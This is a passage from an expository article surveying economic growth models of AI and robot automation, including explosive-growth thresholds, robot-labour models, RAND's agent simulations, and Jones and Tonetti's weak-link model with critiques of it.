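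The ratio of one third is an average, and industries differ widely. Trammell and Korinek point out that the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which suggests a ratio of about 5. For AI software they infer a ratio above one. If those two fields could drive progress elsewhere, much less automation might be enough.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The technological feedback is that research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI workers, who improve both chips and software. The economic feedback is that higher output pays for more computing and research. Davidson and colleagues prove that the economy in their model heads for a singularity if these feedbacks together outweigh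 the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether they do depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector.

In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists report a threshold of only 13% if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy several times as far toward the threshold as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished so slowly.

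A simpler model with a single kind of research shows why the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in both production and research, and tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Trammell and Korinek's condition for an explosion then becomes

f × λ/β > (1 − α) × (1 − f)

With α at one third and the economy-wide return to research also at one third, AI would have to do more than 67% of the tasks. If research everywhere were as productive as it has been in chips, where the ratio is 5, the threshold would fall to 12%. Trammell and Korinek warn that the estimate of 5 assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from advances in other industries. If they did gain, their own research has been less productive than the estimate implies, and the threshold would be above 12%.

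Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach the singularity. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation assume an elasticity of one between tasks, so the tasks left to people never cap output. If tasks are complements, the Baumol effect weakens the feedback as the economy grows, and a fixed 13% is no longer enough. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect. Because they consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, how the share of automated tasks changes over time is a better guide than the fixed threshold.

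Anton Korinek, one of the four, also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which automated research matters very little. The paper sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 and models the American economy to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Yet faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity over the whole period.

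The short horizon explains part of the gap, since ideas take time to accumulate. The model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues say it cannot produce an explosion driven by research and probably understates the effect. The model also assumes that AI takes over only cognitive tasks, so the pace of research still depends on people doing physical work that capable robots could do, such as building equipment and running experiments.

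## Have economists already modelled robots that replace workers?

Economists have modelled robots that replace workers many times. David Ricardo wrote about machines that substitute for labour in 1821, and formal growth models with intelligent machines date from at least 2001. Some of this work comes from mainstream institutions, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But for a long time there was little of it. Berg, Buffie and Zanna still described the theoretical literature as "quite small" in their 2018 IMF paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*

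The models also test Shulman's claim that standard growth theory implies explosive growth once factories can manufacture labour. In some, output doubles every 18 months, and in others robots stop growth. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what robots cost, who saves, and how much investment goes into robots.

### Cheaper machine workers

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, made a small change to a textbook growth model. He defined labour as the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to do their jobs:

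Y = A × (H + U)^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Here H is people and U is intelligent machines, which substitute for people perfectly. M is ordinary computers, which complement labour, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose this sum and his other numbers to be conservative.

In one model, intelligent machines at first cost more than they earn, so nobody builds them. Wages rise along with output per person, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. But computer prices halve every two years, so the machines eventually become worth building. Growth then jumps to 45% a year, compounded continuously, and output doubles every 18 months. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

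Hanson then replaced the sudden switch with a range of jobs that either people or machines can do. Every job complements the others, so machines raise wages while they do only a few jobs but can lower wages once they do most. The model can therefore fit both a long history of machines helping workers and a future in which machines replace them. The change could still be quick. If people's advantage over computers were three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

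Most of the 45% comes from the falling price of computers. Once machines do all the work, Hanson's formula reduces to

growth = (1% + 0.27 × yearly fall in the price of machine workers) / 0.23

A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. If a robot, including its body, got cheaper by only 5% a year, the formula would give growth of about 10%. Hanson also assumes that firms can build machines instantly and that the machines never wear out.

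Other changes to the model matter less or raise growth. If customers insist on human service for a fifth of what labour contributes today, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Growth is far more sensitive to how technology improves. In a version where technology improves with production experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

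Berg and colleagues arrived at much lower numbers. They separate robots, which compete with workers, from ordinary capital such as buildings and conventional machines, which complements both:

Y = F(K, V), where V = G(L, b × Z)

V is the total supply of labour services from people (L) and robots (Z), and b is the productivity of a robot. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 between ordinary capital and labour services, and ranges from 2.5 to infinity between robots and people.

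More robots make buildings and ordinary machines more profitable, so investment in them rises, which in turn makes robots more profitable. This feedback accounts for most of the gain in output. If robots become three times as productive and the elasticity is 2.5, output eventually rises by 71%, but it would rise by only 21% if the stock of buildings and ordinary machines stayed fixed.

| Elasticity between robots and people | Robots become this many times as productive | Long-run rise in output | Long-run rise in wages | Improvement needed for endless growth |
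|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 71% | 24% | 6.4 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 47% | 8% | 2 times |
| 10 | 1.3 | 202% | 12% | 1.36 times |

These are one-time gains, and the economy takes decades to reach them. Even if the 71% gain arrived within twenty years, it would add less than three percentage points a year to growth. Wages fall before they rise, and in the first row they take twenty years to recover.

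Berg and colleagues treat endless growth as a special result of perfect substitution, but their equations also produce it when robots are imperfect substitutes and improve enough. Robots start out with 6.15% of the cost of labour services, and growth never stops if

0.0615 × (improvement in robots)^(σ − 1) ≥ 1

where σ is the elasticity between robots and people. The last column of the table follows from this condition. Past that point, the return on capital never drops to the level at which its owners stop adding to it.

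Growth can continue forever and still be slow. When robots are perfect substitutes for people, Berg and colleagues' economy follows the same saving rule as the simple robot economy. Ignoring the cost of installing new capital quickly, growth is half the amount by which the return on capital exceeds 11% a year (5% for wear plus 6% for impatience). Their example starts with a return of 11%, so growth is zero, and then makes robots two thirds more productive. The return rises to about 15%, and the economy grows by only about 2% a year. The simple robot economy grew by 22% a year because its capital earned 53%. Berg and colleagues start at the point where robots have only just become worth buying, so a modest improvement in robots leads to modest growth.

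### Who builds the robots, and who pays for them

In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) worked out what has to be automated for growth to continue without any new technology. In their model, every industry combines machines with tasks that either people or robots can do. The most important industry to automate is the one that makes robots.

In the main example, a robot does a fraction ν of a worker's job. Robot factories need both machines and task work, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 between them. One unit of task work can then produce at most two units of robot work, however many machines the factory has, so a robot employed there produces at most 2ν robots' worth of work. If ν is below one half, robots cannot replace themselves, firms never use them, and growth eventually stops. If ν is above one half, robots can make more robots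 without human help, and investment alone can keep the economy growing. Workers' share of income then falls towards zero.

More generally, if task work has weight m in robot production and the elasticity σ is below one, the condition is

ν > m^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is one or more, robots can always reproduce themselves, because enough machines can make up for any shortage of task work. Even if machines and task work are complements in robot production, lasting growth is still possible if robots are good enough at the tasks.

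Growth in this model requires both self-replication and some households patient enough to invest at the return that robots offer. At ν = 0.51, robots can barely reproduce themselves, and a machine earns less than 1% of its cost in each period, which would not cover normal wear. Ray and Mookherjee prove that growth continues when both conditions hold, but they do not estimate how fast it would be.

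Robots can even stop growth if they reduce the income of the people who invest. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) describe an economy in which people do unskilled work when young and save part of their wages to invest in skills and machines, which support them in old age. In their example, machines that substitute perfectly for unskilled workers suddenly become ten times as productive. The young worker's wage drops from 5.10 to 2.53. Old people, who own the machines, receive a windfall and spend it. The young have less to invest, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills and earns even lower wages. Only the people who were already old when the machines improved are better off. A government could prevent this by taxing part of the windfall and investing it for later generations.

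Gasteiger and Prettner (2022), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, reach the same kind of result in an economy where returns to capital do not diminish, which should allow endless growth. The simple robot economy with perfect substitutes shows why growth stops. Wages there do not rise as robots multiply, so if people save only from wages, total saving does not rise either and can pay for only a limited number of robots.

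In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found cases in which small improvements in robots make later generations poorer but large ones make them richer. Harm was more likely when people saved little. Berg and colleagues point out that in one version of this model the economy either grows for ever or shrinks for ever, and that shrinking is much more likely with the numbers Sachs and colleagues chose.

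These bleak results depend on wage earners doing all the saving, which is a poor description of a rich economy. Berg and colleagues assume instead that workers spend everything they earn and owners of capital do the investing. They argue that this fits the United States better, where most ordinary wage earners live from one pay cheque to the next. Under this assumption, robots shift income towards the people who invest. The real economy lies somewhere between the two assumptions, but growth could continue as long as owners reinvested a good part of what their robots earned. A model in which owners reinvest nothing shows one way the boom could fail, but it is weak evidence that the boom would fail.

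### Growth at the speed of computing

Recent models treat computing power as the input that replaces people. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how complex they are for a computer, and growth in their full-automation scenarios is about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, puts business-as-usual growth at about 2% a year. It also describes an "aggressive" scenario with fewer very complex tasks, in which machines can do everything within five years. Growth speeds up sooner in that scenario, and workers soon earn no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

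Computing power may earn very high returns during the transition, because there is not yet enough of it to do all the work it could. Korinek and Suh expect those returns to fall to the same level as returns on other capital once firms have built enough, though this could take a long time. They also find that slowing automation could greatly benefit workers, but the lost output would be a growing share of what the economy could have produced.

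Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do every job, given enough computing power, by controlling machines when the work is physical. He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. "Supplementary" work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, can stay at a fixed level without holding back the rest of the economy.

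Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so only computing power can expand that work indefinitely. People may still do some of it alongside computers, but each person is then worth the computing power he or she saves. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

Y = A × (computing power + human work measured in computing power)

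The contributions of computing power and people to output now add together, even if each multiplied the other's output before. As computing power grows, people's contribution becomes negligible by comparison, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. People may keep some supplementary work without changing this long-run rate.

If computers also do scientific research, growth is faster:

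output growth = computing growth × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, which corresponds to the ratio of one third for the American economy, output grows a third faster than computing power.

Restrepo concludes that even this economy does not reach a singularity, because he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the rest of the economy. His model therefore leaves out the feedback from output to investment that produces a singularity in other models.

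His model is still compatible with explosive growth. He cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If output grew at that rate, it would be almost exactly at the threshold for explosive growth, and automated research would push it over. But computing was able to grow this fast partly because it used a small share of the world's energy and capital. For computers to do physical work as well, power plants and robot bodies would have to grow at the same pace.

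### The same economy with AI as a tool and as a worker

RAND, an American research organisation, has published an unusually direct comparison. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, ran one growth model twice, once with AI as a tool for people and once with AI as an additional supply of labour. In "Tool World", output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

and AI affects it only by helping researchers improve technology, A. In "Agent World", AI agents work alongside people and substitute for them perfectly:

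Y = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

Here ω is how much work an agent does relative to a person. It ranges from 1 to 10, partly because an agent can work around the clock.

The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has and how much each agent needs. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on computing, whose price falls by 15% a year. After a "takeoff" date between 2026 and 2030, each unit of equipment supports more agents as computing gets cheaper. This is Sytsma's simple way of representing agents that help create more agents.

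In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research on their own, and each does as much as 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. He drew 1,000 sets of values, spread evenly across the possible combinations, and simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 with each set. Both worlds start with the same output, capital, population and technology. A version without AI serves as the baseline.

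| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth, 2025–2045 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World | not given | 1 | 3.55 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap is 2.6 points. In about 2% of the draws, Agent World grows slightly more slowly because agents are scarce and inefficient. At the other extreme, it grows more than 10 points a year faster.

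Sytsma gives several figures for how much larger Agent World's output is by 2045. The mean is 3.55 times Tool World's output, which Sytsma rounds to 3.6 and also describes loosely as "three times" and "nearly four times". Relative to an economy without AI, the mean is 3.68 times, rounded to 3.7. A few extreme runs pull these means upwards. Compounding the median growth rates for twenty years makes Agent World only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World, which is a better guide to a typical run.

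Growth rises sharply in runs where AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers. In Sytsma's main results, these economies grow more than 30 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045, although he gives the difference as 25 points or more in his summary and more than 15 in his introduction. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, the gain is small. He argues that this is because only a very large number of AI researchers can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

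He suggests that partial adoption of AI in research may therefore capture little of the benefit. The simulations are weak evidence for this, because the share of AI researchers is an outcome of each run, and runs with cheap, plentiful agents have more of them in factories and offices as well as in research. So comparing runs cannot separate the effect of automating research from the effect of having a huge workforce.

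### Why average growth stays below 30%

Perfect substitution lets agents replace people, but it does not determine how many agents there are. In Sytsma's simulations, growth depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing supports. The simulated agents each need between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days of computing. (A petaFLOP-day is the work of a computer that does a million billion operations a second for a day.) If these are yearly amounts, the lower figure is close to the computing a human brain does in a year of working hours, by the estimate Sytsma uses. The least efficient agents need a thousand times as much, so in some runs AI can do every job but is too expensive to do most of them.

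The share of output that goes into computing is the next most important factor in the size of the gap. Sytsma draws it from a range of 0.3% to 10% and keeps it fixed for the whole run, however profitable agents become. In the simple robot economy, robots that paid for themselves in nine months attracted all new investment. A fixed share prevents this, which is a strong reason to expect lower growth from his model than from one in which investors choose what to buy.

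Agents also need other capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines. If the total work of people and agents doubles while other capital stays the same, output rises by 57%. The economy saves between 20% and 30% of its output, so other capital takes time to catch up.

The twenty-year average also hides growth that comes late. In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead. An economy that grew by 2% a year for fifteen years and then by 30% a year for five would average only 8.4%. Some of Sytsma's economies reach explosive growth by 2045, but their averages mostly cover the years before it.

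Sytsma leaves out several things that could slow growth further, including energy shortages, unemployment during the transition, and AI that does not do what people want. He notes that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if AI agents complemented people.

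## How much do the tasks that still need people hold growth back?

Many growth economists respond to the robot models by arguing that some tasks will need people for a long time and will hold growth back. How much these tasks hold growth back depends partly on what happens to displaced workers. If those workers stay idle, automating all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. If they move to the remaining tasks and firms buy enough equipment for them, output could more than double. The effect on growth also depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In simulations that include both factors, growth reaches either 2.5% a year by 2075 or nearly 10% by 2040.

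### Weak links between tasks

The term "weak link" goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger even though the rest of the shuttle worked. Aghion and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI, which they treated as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, growth comes from machines taking over more tasks, at a pace the economists set in advance. Neither machines nor people get better at a given task.

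In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people improve at different rates, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. As in the restaurant example, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and only different tasks are complements. Robots in the model can therefore replace workers completely, one task at a time.

To find out how fast machines have taken over tasks since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

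From these figures, Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth, even with the same improvement in machines. Improving machines at the same tasks adds less and less to output because the other tasks hold it back.

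The estimates from ChatGPT are shaky. If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, the advantage of machines could be as small as 0.1 points a year. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results.

### Infinite output from some tasks

How much would the economy gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks? In a CES economy, the change in output follows from each task's share of income:

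(new output / old output)^ρ = sum of [share × (new task output / old task output)^ρ]

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum. If tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, the sum falls from 1 to 1 − s. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

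Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's income, or one third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, they estimate that unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by about 18%, though the formula gives 19% to the nearest whole number.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
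|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (33% of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones has since used a larger share for cognitive work. In his summer 2026 essay, replacing all cognitive labour affects 50% of the economy's inputs and raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives 19% when σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports from a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

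These gains look tiny for an infinite improvement, mainly because the formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. It holds the output of every other task at its old level, so programmers, accountants and lawyers whose work AI now does for free add nothing to the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti present this calculation as a preliminary to their full model, in which workers do move, so the 18% is a poor guide to the eventual effect of automating cognitive work.

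### Moving the freed workers

The formula is easy to rework. The inputs that did the automated tasks earned a share s of income, and those in the remaining tasks earned 1 − s. If all the freed inputs move, and are worth as much in their new tasks as in their old ones, the inputs in the remaining tasks increase by a factor of 1/(1 − s). With constant returns to scale, total output increases by the same factor on top of the original gain:

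new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the gain is now 78% instead of 19%. The larger exponent also appears in Jones and Tonetti's own formula for labour productivity, which rises as a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer tasks.

The 78% is calculated as if the freed inputs spread evenly across all the tasks that AI has not automated, including those done by ordinary machines. In practice, the freed inputs are people, who would mostly move to other tasks done by people. Physical labour and ordinary machines each earn about a third of income in this example, so they can be treated separately in the same CES formula.

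| What happens in the remaining tasks (σ = 0.3) | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 19% |
| Freed workers double the human workforce, with no extra machines | 48% |
| Inputs rise by half in every task | 78% |
| Freed workers double the human workforce, and investment doubles the machines | 138% |

Without extra machines, the new electricians and builders lack tools and vehicles, and the gain is 48%. Investment can eventually remove that shortage, which raises the gain to 138%. These figures overstate the gain in one respect, because they measure people by their pay. A lawyer who earns three times as much as a builder counts as three builders after changing jobs. Retraining also takes time, and some people could not do the remaining work at all.

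The same reasoning explains why Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a much larger number. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The people freed from the other 19 tasks would move to the last one and do 20 times as much of it.

The table gives the limit on output, as a multiple of its starting level, when machines become infinitely productive at 95% of the work.

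| σ between tasks | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's figure of 20 matches the case of σ = 0, in which the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. This is the most pessimistic elasticity possible, and any substitution between tasks raises the limit above 20. Jones and Tonetti also consider people keeping 5% of tasks for ever, but they use the smaller exponent, which gives only a 3.6-fold gain at σ = 0.3. The larger exponent gives a 72-fold gain. The difference comes entirely from whether the 19 out of 20 workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks.

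Binder's calculation makes three other generous assumptions. The first is that there are enough robots to do 20 times as much of everything else, which would take years of investment. The second is that anyone can do the remaining task. If only a tenth of the freed workers could do it, as might be the case with surgery, the workforce there would grow 2.9-fold instead of 20-fold. The third is that people do all 20 tasks at the start. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people now do only 19% of tasks, so if that share fell to 5%, the number of workers per remaining task could rise 3.8-fold. At σ = 0, output could also grow at most 3.8-fold.

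Even with the low limits, a few tasks that always need people could end explosive growth without preventing it. At 30% a year, output takes about five years to grow 3.8-fold and eleven years to grow 20-fold. Binder expects that by the time the economy had grown 20-fold, people would probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks too. That is a guess, but those tasks would be extremely expensive by then, which would give people a strong reason to try.

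### Growth while machines take over

Jones and Tonetti's main simulations let workers move, so the static formula's error does not affect them. The simulations also generate automation within the model. New ideas improve machines at every task and improve people slightly. As machines get cheaper relative to people, firms automate more tasks, which raises output. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, so higher output brings more ideas and still more automation, a feedback that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

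Jones and Tonetti have revised the paper several times, most recently in November 2026, and its numbers have changed. The figures here are from the March draft unless another date is given.

They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In the slow version, automation continues as it has in American private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points. In both versions, people get only 0.5% better at their own tasks each year.

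Since history cannot show what will happen to the last few human tasks, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about them.

| The last human tasks | Slow version, in the long run | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Growth explodes | Infinite income before 2060 |
| They dwindle but never quite disappear | Growth rises towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
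| People always keep 3% of tasks | Growth falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

In the slow version, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Under each assumption, growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

People do 19% of tasks now. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, people's share will take 79 years to fall to 5% and 109 years to fall to 3%. The flywheel speeds this up somewhat, but for most of the century firms are still automating tasks that machines can do under all three assumptions. So whether machines can ever do the last 3% makes no difference until people's share is close to 3%.

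The slow forecast for this century comes from the pace at which machines take over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the past. Their model can still give 2.5% growth in 2075 even if robots will one day do every job, so the forecast does not depend on robots always needing people.

Growth in the fast version starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Updated figures that Jones showed in May 2026 put growth in 2040 at 13%. That is still well short of explosive growth, but it passes 30% later and goes on to a singularity in two of the three cases. The dates should not be taken literally, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at twice its actual long-run rate. It is better to count from when machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as computers have. Growth then takes about 20 years from that point to reach 10%, and income becomes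 infinite in less than 40.

### How sensitive the simulations are

When human tasks dwindle without disappearing, one number decides whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ (phi), and it measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself through research, investment and automation. If Φ is below one, growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. The slow version has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, which together produce the 19%. The fast version has a Φ of 2.06.

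When Φ is so close to one, small changes in it greatly alter the long-run result. The economy would settle at 9% growth if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if it were 0.97, and just above one it would head for a singularity. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that Φ was above one with numbers based on the whole economy, so growth exploded in the model, but by March it no longer did. Yet their estimate of the extra income in 2060 changed only from 19% to 13%. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about where growth ends up.

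A rough formula shows what Φ depends on:

Φ ≈ [people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / current growth

With people improving at 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and output growth of 3%, it gives about 0.98. A higher σ, the elasticity between tasks, makes the weak links less of a constraint and raises Φ. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), other models of growth from AI set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and one from the research group Epoch AI uses 0.61. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 because they regard the measured elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit on σ, since firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks.

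At σ = 0.61, the rough formula gives a Φ of 1.62, so even the historical pace of automation would end in a singularity. It would still be slow to arrive. Jones and Tonetti approximate the time to infinite income as

years = 1 / [(Φ − 1) × initial growth]

which comes to about 80 years when growth starts at 2%. The approximation is probably too short, because it gives 23 years for the fast version, where the full simulation takes nearly 40. Doubling the elasticity therefore changes whether growth explodes but not whether it does so soon. For the next few decades, the speed at which machines improve and take over tasks matters more.

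Jones and Tonetti also restrict investment, fixing it at 20% of output even when machines can do nearly everything. In the models where robots replace workers, high returns lead people to invest much more. The fixed rate matters little this century in the slow version, because machines remain far from doing all the work, but it probably delays explosive growth in the fast version.

### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

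Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the model a very reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. A growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago, and nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey wrote about the January draft, but the March version has the same structure he criticises.

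One of his objections is that innovation in the model has no direction. A single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so machines that are bad at nursing stay bad at it relative to accounting. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy would become very expensive, and companies would aim their research at it. The model captures some of this indirectly, because firms were already trying to save on expensive labour during the decades that Jones and Tonetti measured. But it cannot capture research becoming much better at improving machines at whichever task is scarce.

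Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which would give each task three possible sources of output:

output of a task = machines' work + people's work + digital workers' work

The economy could build up digital workers by investing in AI, as it builds up other capital. Adding them changes the mathematics less than it seems to, because machines in the original model can already replace people at any task they are good enough at. A digital worker would make a difference if it were good at many tasks at once. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over easy tasks first and hard ones later, over a century. A robot with general abilities could take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years, so the last human tasks would matter much sooner.

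Bayesian Investor similarly argues that the elasticity of substitution no longer makes labour a limit on growth once the weak links are no longer tasks that people do. Other scarce inputs, such as energy, could still become weak links.

Coey's most general objection is that the model's parameters come from several decades of data, although the most important evidence about AI is from the past three to five years. AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would make ideas easier to find. Φ is 0.95 in the slow version, so making research just over 5% more productive in the long run, by the model's measure, would push Φ above one. That would change the distant future far more than the next few decades. To speed up growth soon, AI would also have to make machines take over tasks much faster than the historical rate of 1.7% a year.

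The model also leaves out AI that improves AI. It treats research as producing one general kind of idea, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do model that feedback, but they calculate their low thresholds for explosive growth without weak links.

Coey's last suggestion concerns people who use AI as a tool. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so a better machine never makes a nurse better at nursing. If AI did help people with the tasks that machines cannot do alone, people's productivity could grow faster than the assumed 0.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by introspection, to fit the low productivity growth they measured for people. If some tasks always need people, that figure becomes the growth rate of the whole economy, so a modest change to it would matter a great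 deal.

Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he doesn't offer his own growth rate. But his objections show that the slow version assumes AI automates work no faster than earlier technologies did. Applying its forecast to robots that can do most jobs leaves out the main reason to expect faster growth.

### Jones on machines that can do every task

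In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones starts by granting a possibility that Shulman thinks economists overlook: machines could perform every task a human can, with AI doing the cognitive work and AI plus advanced robots doing the physical work. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but he expects the acceleration to be slow because automating the vast majority of weak links will take a long time.

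Jones considers two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI first automates software engineering, then most cognitive work. Large numbers of AIs doing research invent better chips and robots, which automate physical work. In the other, AI resembles earlier inventions. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next one needed to keep it at 2%.

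Jones expects the truth to lie between the two. In the version of his essay published in summer 2026, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He finished the essay before going on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, a leading AI company.

Jones's examples show why a machine that does most of a job may not replace the worker. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose pay would fall if AI took over the entire job. Even automating driving has been slow. A self-driving car won a US government race in 2005, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years later.

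Self-driving cars are good evidence that a machine can take decades to go from a demonstration to ordinary use, but weaker evidence about general-purpose robots. Engineers developed them for one task, and much of that work did not carry over to cooking or construction. Jones's slow acceleration is likely if each physical job needs its own 20-year programme, but if the same AI can learn most jobs, the delays would overlap instead of adding up.

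Economists who expect very capable AI can still share Jones's caution about timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Jones also expects large effects eventually, and believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

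## How fast could an economy of robots and factories copy itself?

How fast a robot economy could grow depends on how much each unit of capital produces, and Latham-Proença found no credible figure for an economy of robots, power plants and mines. Binder estimated one from official records of what American industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, with no new technology beyond the AI and robots. This assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes and already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy meets neither condition, and in his model its first doubling takes several years.

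### The six-week payback

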